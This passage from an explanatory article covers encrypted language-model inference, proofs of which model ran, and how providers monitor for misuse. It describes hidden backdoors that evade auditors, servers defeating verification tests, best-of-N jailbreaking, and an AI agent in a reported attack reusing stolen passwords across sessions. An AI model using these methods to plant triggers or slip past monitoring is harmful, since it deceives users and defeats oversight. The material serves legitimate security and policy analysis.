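These scores identify a model very precisely. Pal and colleagues added up the differences between two sets of scores for the same tokens. Runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9 in total, while a model with one extra step of training differed by at least 471. They measured this without encryption, so an encrypted service would probably need a looser threshold to allow for its approximation errors.

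In protocols that handle each token separately, a server could try to compute only the test positions. With a 100-token prompt, it would guess them correctly about once in 177,000 attempts. Skipping a random half of the tokens would go undetected more often, about one time in eight.

Under FHE, a server that does extra work can defeat the test. It can use the encrypted mask to work out under encryption which tokens are test tokens, then return unaltered scores for those and altered scores for the rest. This doesn't save money, so the test should still deter a provider that wants to cut costs, but it wouldn't stop one that wants to promote a loan.

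### When the client cheats

Providers need protection too, because a client can send false messages to steal the model or manipulate its verdict. MUSE, a 2021 system by Ryan Lehmkuhl and colleagues, guards against clients who steal the weights through interactive protocols. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) addresses manipulation, such as an intruder who keeps altering a photo until a face-recognition system accepts it as an administrator's. Its attack needed three to eight times fewer queries than earlier ones, and its defence, which adds noise to the model's scores, cut the attack's success rate by about 92 per cent. RobPI assumes a semi-honest server, so it does not help users check the model, while Fusion assumes that the client follows the protocol. The two kinds of defence can conflict, because a user who compares the noisy scores with a reference list may wrongly conclude that the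 provider switched the model.

### Proving the computation

Ryffel and colleagues noted that proving which model ran would require the provider to commit to it, which would be computationally demanding. A commitment is a short fingerprint of the weights. After publishing it, the provider can't swap in other weights without creating a detectable mismatch. For each reply, the provider then produces a proof that weights matching the fingerprint generated the reply from the user's prompt. The user's software checks the proof without having the weights. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

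Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose a server claims that

| First matrix | Second matrix | Claimed product |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 26, 10 |
| 1, 3 | 5, 2 | 18, 7 |

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and combines the rows of the first matrix in those proportions: 1 × (2, 4) + 2 × (1, 3) = (4, 10). Multiplying this row by the second matrix gives (62, 24). Combining the rows of the claimed product in the same proportions also gives (62, 24), so the claim passes. If the server had written 27 instead of 26, the checker would have got (63, 24). To cheat, the server would have to make errors that cancel out, such as 28 and 17 in place of 26 and 18, which would require knowing the random numbers in advance. For large matrices, the check takes a tiny fraction of the work of multiplying them.

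This random check is called Freivalds' algorithm. Proof systems for language models extend such checks to the whole calculation and use lookup tables for functions such as softmax. In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved runs of models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for Llama 2 7B.

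Two systems from November 2026 go much further. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a Llama 4 model with 400 billion weights, though the model uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a complete reply from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, including the choice of each token and the point where the reply stops.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
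| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 4, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights |
| Time to prove | 388 seconds for one run | 59 seconds for the next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of the proof | 0.2 MB | About 19 MB | About 141 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, and it doesn't check random token choice. Each Sable proof leaks a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model, so Sable suits open models.

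Solberg estimates that proving an answer takes 41 to 50 times as much computing time as producing it, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. But a provider doesn't have to prove every answer. Suppose users may demand a proof for one answer in 100, chosen at random after the answer has arrived. A provider that switched models for 500 answers would have a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, chance of going undetected. At Solberg's overhead, the proofs would add about half to its computing bill.

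Proofs also require exact arithmetic. Ordinary servers use rounded decimals, and their results vary slightly with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles together. Sable and FlashProve therefore generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. Its versions of the newer Qwen3 models scored within two points of the originals on knowledge and arithmetic tests.

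Song objects that no provider runs such a model in production, and proposes keeping the ordinary software unchanged and proving that a random selection of its calculations is correct to within normal rounding error. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Reducing the share that could be skipped to 10 per cent makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also uses sampling to handle larger models, and reports a single run on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights.

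### Proofs and encryption together

None of these proofs can simply be added to Bel-0, because FlashProve and Sable need a server that can read the prompt. A Bel-0 server would have to prove that it had carried out the right operations on ciphertexts. If this also took 41 times as long as the computation, Bel-0 would need one minute to produce a 100-token answer and then 41 minutes to prove it on the same eight GPUs. Proving would probably take even longer, because Sable gets part of its speed from keeping its numbers within 31 bits, and the numbers in FHE ciphertexts are much larger.

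*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this overhead for open models by giving the client part of the work. The server does the matrix multiplications, and the client does everything else and checks the server's results with a refined version of the random test above. This adds almost no work for the server, though the server can read the prompt in this mode. A laptop that could not run Llama 4 by itself received 7 to 15 checked tokens per second.

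A private mode also hides the prompt and the reply by adding masks to the client's numbers, much as Delphi does. Each multiplication then needs a separate exchange of messages, so this mode works well only when the two machines are close together, for instance in the same data centre. The client also needs data calculated from the weights, and a company with a closed model won't share that data.

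### Cheaper evidence

TEE attestation takes far less computation than a proof. If the signed statement covers the weights as well as the code, it also identifies the model. Song objects that users then have to trust the chip maker's keys and the hardware's resistance to attack, and the 2025 attacks on TEEs support this objection.

Attestation may work better alongside FHE than in place of it. If the encrypted computation ran inside a TEE, users would rely on the hardware only to verify which model ran. An attacker who forged an attestation could switch the model but still couldn't read the prompt, because the machine would never hold the decryption key.

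FHE also makes it easier to check a computation by rerunning it. Operations on ciphertexts use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so two servers that follow the same steps should get identical ciphertexts. An auditor with the weights and the user's evaluation keys could repeat a request and compare the results bit for bit without reading the question. The auditor would need a machine as powerful as the provider's, and a provider with a closed model would have to trust the auditor with the weights.

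Outsiders without any of this can still run statistical tests. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collected several replies to each prompt from a commercial service and from a reference copy of the same model. They compared the similarity of replies within each group to the similarity across groups, to test whether chance could explain the difference. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 services that offered Llama models, and 11 gave replies that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released. Users of those 11 weren't getting exactly the model they had chosen, though the cause could have been rounded weights or a setup mistake rather than fraud.

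*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based on output text alone work poorly when a provider switches the model for only some requests or changes it only slightly. Such tests also need a reference copy of the model, which nobody outside the company has if the model is closed. Without one, auditors can find out whether the service has changed since an earlier test, but not whether it ever ran the advertised model.

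Encryption helps the auditor because a provider that can't read prompts can't recognise a test and switch to the promised model for it, as long as the auditor's account looks like any other. Bel-0 is especially easy to check because Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a good laptop. A user can send Bel-0 a few harmless questions, run them locally with the same settings and compare the answers. Short replies should nearly always match word for word, so if they usually differ, Bel-0 is running something else.

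### A proof of a dishonest model

Even if these proofs work perfectly, a provider could train a model to recommend a lender to people in debt, commit to that model, and correctly prove that it wrote the reply. The commitment therefore protects users only if someone has examined the model.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that testing a model's answers can fail to reveal a backdoor. A dishonest trainer can take any classifier, such as a lender's model that approves or rejects applications, and add a check for a digital signature hidden in the least important digits of the input. When the signature is valid, the model gives the opposite answer. Anyone with the secret signing key can then turn a rejected application into an approved one by changing a few insignificant digits. An auditor without the key, who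 can only submit applications and see the answers, can't find an input on which the altered model differs from the original without forging a signature.

An auditor who reads the weights could spot the signature check in this simple version. But for some training methods that start from random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the trainer can choose those numbers to hide a backdoor even from an auditor with full access to the weights and training data. Detecting the backdoor would mean solving a problem closely related to learning with errors, whose difficulty makes FHE secure.

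This second result covers only certain simple networks, but in 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor into a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. It activates only when the prompt contains a secret. The weights hold that secret in scrambled form, so an auditor can't work out how to trigger the backdoor.

These results are less alarming for the user with the credit card debt than they may seem. This kind of backdoor stays hidden because almost nobody can trigger it, but a model that sells loans to people in debt has to react to ordinary messages about debt, which auditors can also write. To use a secret trigger against ordinary users, the provider would have to add it to their prompts through its app or hidden instructions on the server. An app from an independent developer and a proof that covers the entire input, including the hidden instructions, would block both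 routes.

Auditors may still miss a bias that shows up only in a rare combination of circumstances. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. Independent auditors of a closed model therefore probably need the kind of access that companies are most reluctant to give.

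For some tasks a user can neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how to do this in 2024 for functions with a simple mathematical form. In the toy model with weights 2 and 4, suppose the user wants the result for (3, 5). The user adds a random pair, say (10, 20), and asks for the result for (13, 25), which is 126. The user also asks for the result for (10, 20), which is 100, and subtracts it to get the correct answer, 26. Neither request contained the original input, so a trigger hidden in it had no effect. This method does not work for a request for debt advice, which cannot be split in this way.

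### Guarantees about how a model behaves

A provider can also attach a guarantee about the model's behaviour to each answer. In *Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference* (2022), Nikola Jovanović and colleagues built Phoenix, which does this under FHE. The server makes many copies of the encrypted input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common verdict. If a share p of the noisy copies gives that verdict, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change to the input smaller than

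σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

The insurance applicant from earlier is 40, has an HbA1c of 52 and smokes 9 cigarettes a day. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and 90 per cent of the noisy copies give "low risk", the verdict holds for any change of less than 5 × 1.28 = 6.4 points. The applicant would therefore have got the same verdict with an HbA1c of 57. The server estimates that percentage from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The same method can guarantee a form of fairness. If the designer measures distance so that two applicants who differ only in, say, sex count as close, the guarantee means that they get the same decision.

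The added noise also tends to destroy signatures hidden in an input's least significant digits, and Goldwasser and colleagues had suggested this kind of smoothing as a defence. But the server must run the model under encryption on every noisy copy, so the method is practical only for small classifiers. Phoenix also assumes a semi-honest server, meaning one that follows the protocol. A cheating server could skip the copies and return an invented guarantee, and the client would decrypt it without noticing.

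FairProof, a 2024 system by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, addresses cheating by the provider. The provider commits to its weights and gives each customer a zero-knowledge proof that the fairness guarantee is correct. This keeps the model hidden from the customer, but the provider still sees the customer's data. A loan applicant can get a private decision from Phoenix or a decision with a proven fairness guarantee from FairProof. Combining the two would bring back the overhead of proving an encrypted computation.

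Both systems certify that a decision stays the same when the input changes in specified ways, so a model that recommended the same payday lender to every applicant would pass.

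## What is given up when the provider cannot read its users' messages?

If a hosted model recommended the same payday lender to everyone, a provider that could read the conversations might notice and retrain it, but one that held only ciphertext would have to wait for complaints. Ma and colleagues, who built the two-server system FuseFSS, acknowledge this tension between hiding prompts and overseeing a service.

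OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists four kinds of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Encryption doesn't weaken alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, because that training happens before anyone uses the model. A server can still run a blocking filter on ciphertext. Encryption weakens monitoring the most, since monitoring normally depends on a person or a program reading the traffic.

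### What providers do with readable traffic

Some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's refusals. If each variation has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 300 will succeed 95 per cent of the time. John Hughes and colleagues, who described the method in 2024, got harmful answers from GPT-4o on 89 per cent of their test requests with up to 10,000 attempts each. A provider with readable logs can spot hundreds of nearly identical prompts, whereas an FHE provider would see only that a customer was sending many requests.

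Larger operations are even harder to recognise from single requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

Providers also use their users' conversations to correct their models. *Building safeguards for Claude* says that when Anthropic's detection systems find harmful answers, its staff may change the model's training or hidden instructions. Conversations can also reveal people at risk who never complain. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI could not have made that estimate from ciphertext, and it used such conversations to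 decide what to change in the model.

The law also gives providers reasons to read users' messages. US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general models to keep track of serious incidents and report them. A provider of encrypted inference would learn of an incident only if a user or an outsider told it.

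### Logs as evidence and as a danger

Readable logs can also expose a provider's failures. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They had found the chats on his phone, which encryption would not have prevented. But their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not end the conversations. A provider that couldn't read the messages would have had no flags, so the parents could not have argued that it had been warned. Even when a provider can read messages, monitoring protects users only if the company acts on what it finds.

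The same logs endanger people who have done nothing wrong, as the thefts from AI providers in 2026 showed. Providers can also harm users by misreading what they send. In 2021 a nurse asked a father in San Francisco to photograph his small son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the father's picture as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account, as Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2022.

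Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that a company does not have to choose between safety and privacy. He says encryption, TEEs and attestation can support strong safeguards without staff routinely reading conversations. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

### How Private Safety Processing works

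On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days when business customers used its most capable models, even if they had zero data retention. By default, no employee can read them. If an automated system flags the content, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

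OpenAI offered business customers an alternative in August, a contrast that Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) drew in its headline. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) sets out the system, called Private Safety Processing:

1. A customer sends a request, and OpenAI's existing automated checks examine it on its own.
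2. The prompt and answer stay on servers that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted under the customer's keys, of which its staff have no copy.
3. Automated systems review related requests together. They look for patterns such as repeated probing of the safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.
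4. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the customer. Its staff can't open the content, even after a flag.
6. The customer can investigate in its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant content.

The systems discard the content after analysing it and keep only the signals, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*.

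OpenAI makes one exception to zero data retention. If its systems flag an image as possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps the image so that a person can review and report it. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting such material.

OpenAI didn't explain in its August announcement how software can read content when the company's staff have no key, but promised a technical white paper on this for September. The review software must get the plaintext somehow, most likely because the customer's key service decrypts it for that software alone. That restricts who may read the content, but it isn't encrypted inference, because both the model and the review software work on plaintext. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI was presenting the system and its private inference pilot as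 two halves of an enterprise package.

### Anthropic's version

On 1 September Anthropic announced its own scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists stolen customer passwords among the problems the scheme addresses, since a thief with a valid password looks like an ordinary employee until someone compares the thief's behaviour over time. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems review a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer's security team. Pogorelec reports that the public beta, which opened in November, produces "Safety Cases" that contain neither prompts nor answers. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic.

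| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who can read it for safety review | Automated systems, and a few approved reviewers after a flag | Automated systems | Automated systems, and the customer's own staff |
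| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer in full, and OpenAI in outline | The customer |

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that in August Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. He added that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and that zero data retention shifts the work of investigation rather than removing it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* similarly notes that a regulated company using Anthropic's scheme has to staff the alert queue itself.

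That arrangement suits a bank worried about a dishonest employee or a stolen password. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because a front company set up by criminals would receive the alerts about itself. OpenAI's scheme works better in that case because OpenAI gets a signal and can close the account.

Neither scheme covers the user with the blood test, because both are for organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that OpenAI made its promise to enterprise customers. Anthropic already keeps its consumer customers' chats.

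### A safety signal is an output about the user

OpenAI's signal tells it something about a customer's private content, so it is an output in the sense that the cryptographers' definition uses. Suppose a provider ran the same kind of review under perfect encryption and received only the result. If s(x) is the result of the safety test on prompt x, the guarantee becomes

View(M, x) ≈ Sim(M, s(x))

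The protocol hides everything from the provider except the test's answer. Most people will accept this if the test is "does this person want to build a weapon?" But if somebody changes it to "does this person have diabetes?", the provider learns the diagnosis, and the proof still holds. The hidden debt test also computed a yes-or-no answer under encryption, but the provider never received it.

A signal with eight categories and four levels of severity, plus "nothing found", has 33 possible values, or about five bits. One review therefore reveals little, but the provider can run many reviews and revise the test between them. Users would need to know who writes the test, who can alter it and whether anyone outside the company would notice a change. A public log of every version, like the logs for TEE software, would let outsiders see that the test had changed. Outsiders would also need to examine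 the new version, but companies have a reason to keep misuse tests secret, because attackers could practice against them.

Appeals are difficult because misuse is rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and the review catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 other users. Among a million users, it flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, so about eleven in twelve flags are mistakes. A reviewer who can read the conversations can clear most of these quickly. A provider that sees only a label such as "poisoning, high severity" must either act on a label that is usually wrong or ask for the conversation.

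The user with the blood test might start insulin, worry about an accidental overdose and ask how much would be fatal. If the review software flags the question and the provider suspends the account, the user can get it back only by sending the provider the conversation, which reveals the diabetes. Privacy then lasts only until the software makes a mistake, and mistakes are most likely to affect people who ask sensitive questions.

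OpenAI's business customers are better placed than consumers because they get the full alert, have lawyers, and can choose which records to share. A consumer version would need an independent reviewer who could read the conversation on the user's behalf and tell the provider only the verdict.

### Filtering on the user's device

A provider could put the filter on the user's device, where it can read the prompt before the app encrypts it. Apple planned something similar for photos in 2021. An iPhone would have compared a fingerprint of each photo headed for Apple's cloud with fingerprints of known abuse images. Under a form of secret sharing, each match would have given Apple one part of a key, and Apple could have opened the matching photos only after about 30 matches.

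Within weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting function from an iPhone and produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that Apple or a government could add to the list of banned images. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. The following year it gave much the same reason as the EFF, warning that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

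A filter for chatbot prompts would be easier to defeat than Apple's. Apple's list contained known pictures, but there is no list of all dangerous questions, so the device would need a classifier. An attacker could copy the classifier, test thousands of wordings in private and send only one that passes. Attackers could also remove the filter from the app, unless the server required a zero-knowledge proof that the approved filter had accepted the encrypted prompt. That proof would add even more computation.

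### Filtering inside the encryption

The server can run the filter itself without reading the prompt. It computes an encrypted number b, which is 1 if the prompt breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and returns

b × R + (1 − b) × H

where R is a refusal and H is the normal answer. This is the selector from the hidden debt test, used this time to block a harmful request. The user can't switch it off, and the provider doesn't learn whether it refused. Bel-0 takes under five seconds to read a prompt and produce the first token, so a filter of similar size that checked only prompts would add seconds to each request.

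This filter judges each request alone, so it wouldn't stop best-of-N attacks unless the server also kept a count. The server can do that under encryption by adding up the values of b. If four requests give 1, 0, 1 and 1, the encrypted total is 3, and the server can combine the total with the selector to refuse everything once it reaches, say, 10. The count works only while the user keeps the same key. Changing keys with Bel-0's method means uploading 45 gigabytes, and the provider could also limit each account to one key. Even then, the provider would never find out which attacks got through, so it couldn't use them to improve the filter.

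Revealing b to the provider is harder under FHE, because only the client can decrypt it and a dishonest client would report 0. It is easy in a two-server system, where the servers can exchange their shares of b and add them. For example, if the arithmetic wraps at 100 and the shares are 76 and 25, they sum to 101, which wraps to 1. The user would see nothing unusual and could not tell whether the servers had combined only their shares of b or their shares of the prompt as well.

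### Limiting use without knowing the user

A provider can also ignore the content and limit how much anyone can do. Anonymous credentials let it do so without learning who sent which request. One kind relies on blind signatures, and a toy version with arithmetic that wraps at 33 works like this:

1. The user's app picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which wraps to 7, and sends the 7 to the provider.
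2. The provider checks that the user has paid. It signs the 7 by raising it to a secret power, also 7 in this example, which gives 28 after wrapping.
3. The app divides 28 by its blinding number and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5.
4. Later the app connects through a relay and sends 5 and 14 with a question. The provider checks that 14³, or 2,744, wraps to 5, and crosses the token off so that nobody can use it twice.

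The provider signed a 7 and later received a 5, and it cannot connect the two. If it issues each user 50 tokens a day, an attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding on the first day and needs six days to reach 95 per cent. The limit slows attackers but does not stop them, and it does nothing about someone who needs only one harmful answer. Under FHE the tokens also hide less, because the user's evaluation keys link the requests anyway.

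Rate limits don't help a provider notice that its model treats people badly, but users could report bad replies. Messaging apps already let the recipient of an abusive message report it with cryptographic evidence that the sender wrote it. A chatbot's server could similarly sign each encrypted answer, so that a user who chose to disclose the plaintext could prove where it came from. In April 2025, users' public complaints helped expose excessive flattery in a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI's tests before release had missed. But people can only report what they notice, and few of the shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment noticed a bias that the chatbot was hiding. A provider can find some of the faults that users miss by running its model on invented conversations or paying volunteers to share real ones.

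### Assistants inside encrypted messaging

Defenders of encrypted messaging disagree about how far an AI assistant can fit into it. Portnoy and Klosowski, who write for the EFF, think secure messaging and AI remain in conflict. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the phone, but they question whether TEEs solve the problem when a company's server does the computing.

In their 2024 paper *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Mallory Knodel and colleagues argued that companies can't train shared models on encrypted messages and still call the service end-to-end encrypted. They thought processing messages on a server may be compatible with end-to-end encryption, provided that no third party can see or use the messages and that the system uses them only to fulfil the user's own requests. They also wanted assistants to be off until users turn them on.

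A safety review that reports to the provider would probably fail their condition, since the user didn't request it. A filter that runs inside the encryption and can only refuse requests would come closer to meeting it, because nothing leaves the protocol, although one could object that the filter uses the message for the provider's purposes. The condition protects people in a conversation from having their words reused, but it leaves the provider little room to look for abuse.

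Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in a January 2025 blog post that he was fairly impressed by Apple's protected servers, but he asked who an AI agent really works for. An assistant that has read all its owner's messages could answer questions about them, and a government could demand to ask those questions. The police could then ask something like "has this person discussed buying drugs?" without needing the messages themselves. Green connected this with European proposals to make messaging companies scan for child abuse and grooming.

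His point applies to safety signals. Once a company has built a channel that reports on private conversations, a government can order it to report another category of content, and the company will find it hard to argue that this is technically impossible. A filter that only refuses requests is safer in this respect, because changing its test would cause wrong refusals, which users would see, but would not generate reports about users.

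### Is a ciphertext personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered how this applies to a recipient without the key to coded data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key linking codes to names. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) faulted the SRB for not telling the commenters about Deloitte.

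The Court held that the comments were personal data for the SRB, but were personal data for Deloitte only if it had means it could reasonably use to identify the writers. The SRB still had to tell the writers about Deloitte, because its duty to inform them arose when it collected the comments and depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them.

The ruling's disclosure requirement applies easily to encrypted models. A hospital that sends patients' data to one should tell them which company receives it, even if that company can't read it. The rest of the ruling is harder to apply, because Deloitte could read the comments but didn't know who had written them, while a provider of encrypted inference usually knows who the user is but can't read the text. The account, the IP address and the time of each request are therefore personal data for the provider, whether or not the prompt is.

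It is unclear whether the encrypted prompt itself counts as the user's personal data when the provider holds it. If the provider argues that it can't read the ciphertext, the user can cite *Nowak* (2017), in which the Court held that information can relate to a person through its purpose or effect as well as its content. A provider that computes on someone's encrypted debts to decide which loan to show them affects that person, even if it reads nothing. That argument seems stronger when the provider runs a hidden test on the user's data than when it only returns an answer.

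In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the Court's relative approach into the GDPR, so that information wouldn't count as personal for an organisation that can't identify the person. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt the change because they thought it would narrow the concept of personal data too far. They do view the technology itself favourably. In their 2021 guidance on sending data to countries with excessive state surveillance, they accepted splitting data between independent companies as effective protection, but found no effective measure for a cloud service that needs the plaintext.

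### Access, erasure and liability

A user who asks an encrypted provider for a copy of their data would get account records and ciphertext that only the user's own device can open. This is reasonable, since the user already has the conversation. But any safety signal the provider keeps is readable and attached to an account. An entry such as "poisoning, high severity" is personal data about an identifiable customer, and an individual user could ask to see it, correct it or have it erased.

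The GDPR also restricts purely automated decisions that seriously affect people, and gives them a right to human intervention when such decisions are allowed. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court held that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A safety signal that leads almost automatically to a suspension raises the same issue, if losing the account is serious enough. The human reviewer would need evidence to examine, so the user would again have to choose between disclosing messages and losing the appeal.

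Users can make an encrypted history unreadable by deleting their key. Asking the provider to delete the ciphertext is still worthwhile, because a future attack on Ring-LWE could make any remaining copies readable.

Some laws favor companies that don't know about illegal content on their services. US law requires a company to report child abuse material that it knows about but doesn't require it to search, so a provider that adopted encrypted inference could stop reporting without breaking the law. EU rules similarly shield companies from liability for other people's illegal content that they host until they know about it, but this protection fits a chatbot poorly because the provider's own model writes the replies.

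Not knowing what users wrote protects a provider much less against claims for harm from a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and an injured person doesn't have to show that the maker knew of the defect. If the user with an HbA1c of 7.1 per cent read in a model's reply that they needn't worry, and untreated diabetes then damaged their eyesight, they could claim compensation. The user with the credit card debt probably couldn't, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not losses from a bad loan.

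Claimants still have to prove the defect and the damage, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. A provider of encrypted inference could hand over its model and test results but not the conversation, which it never had in readable form. No court has yet decided whether a company that designed its service not to hold such evidence has failed to disclose it. Until one does, users who might need to make a claim would be safer keeping their own copies of what the model told them.
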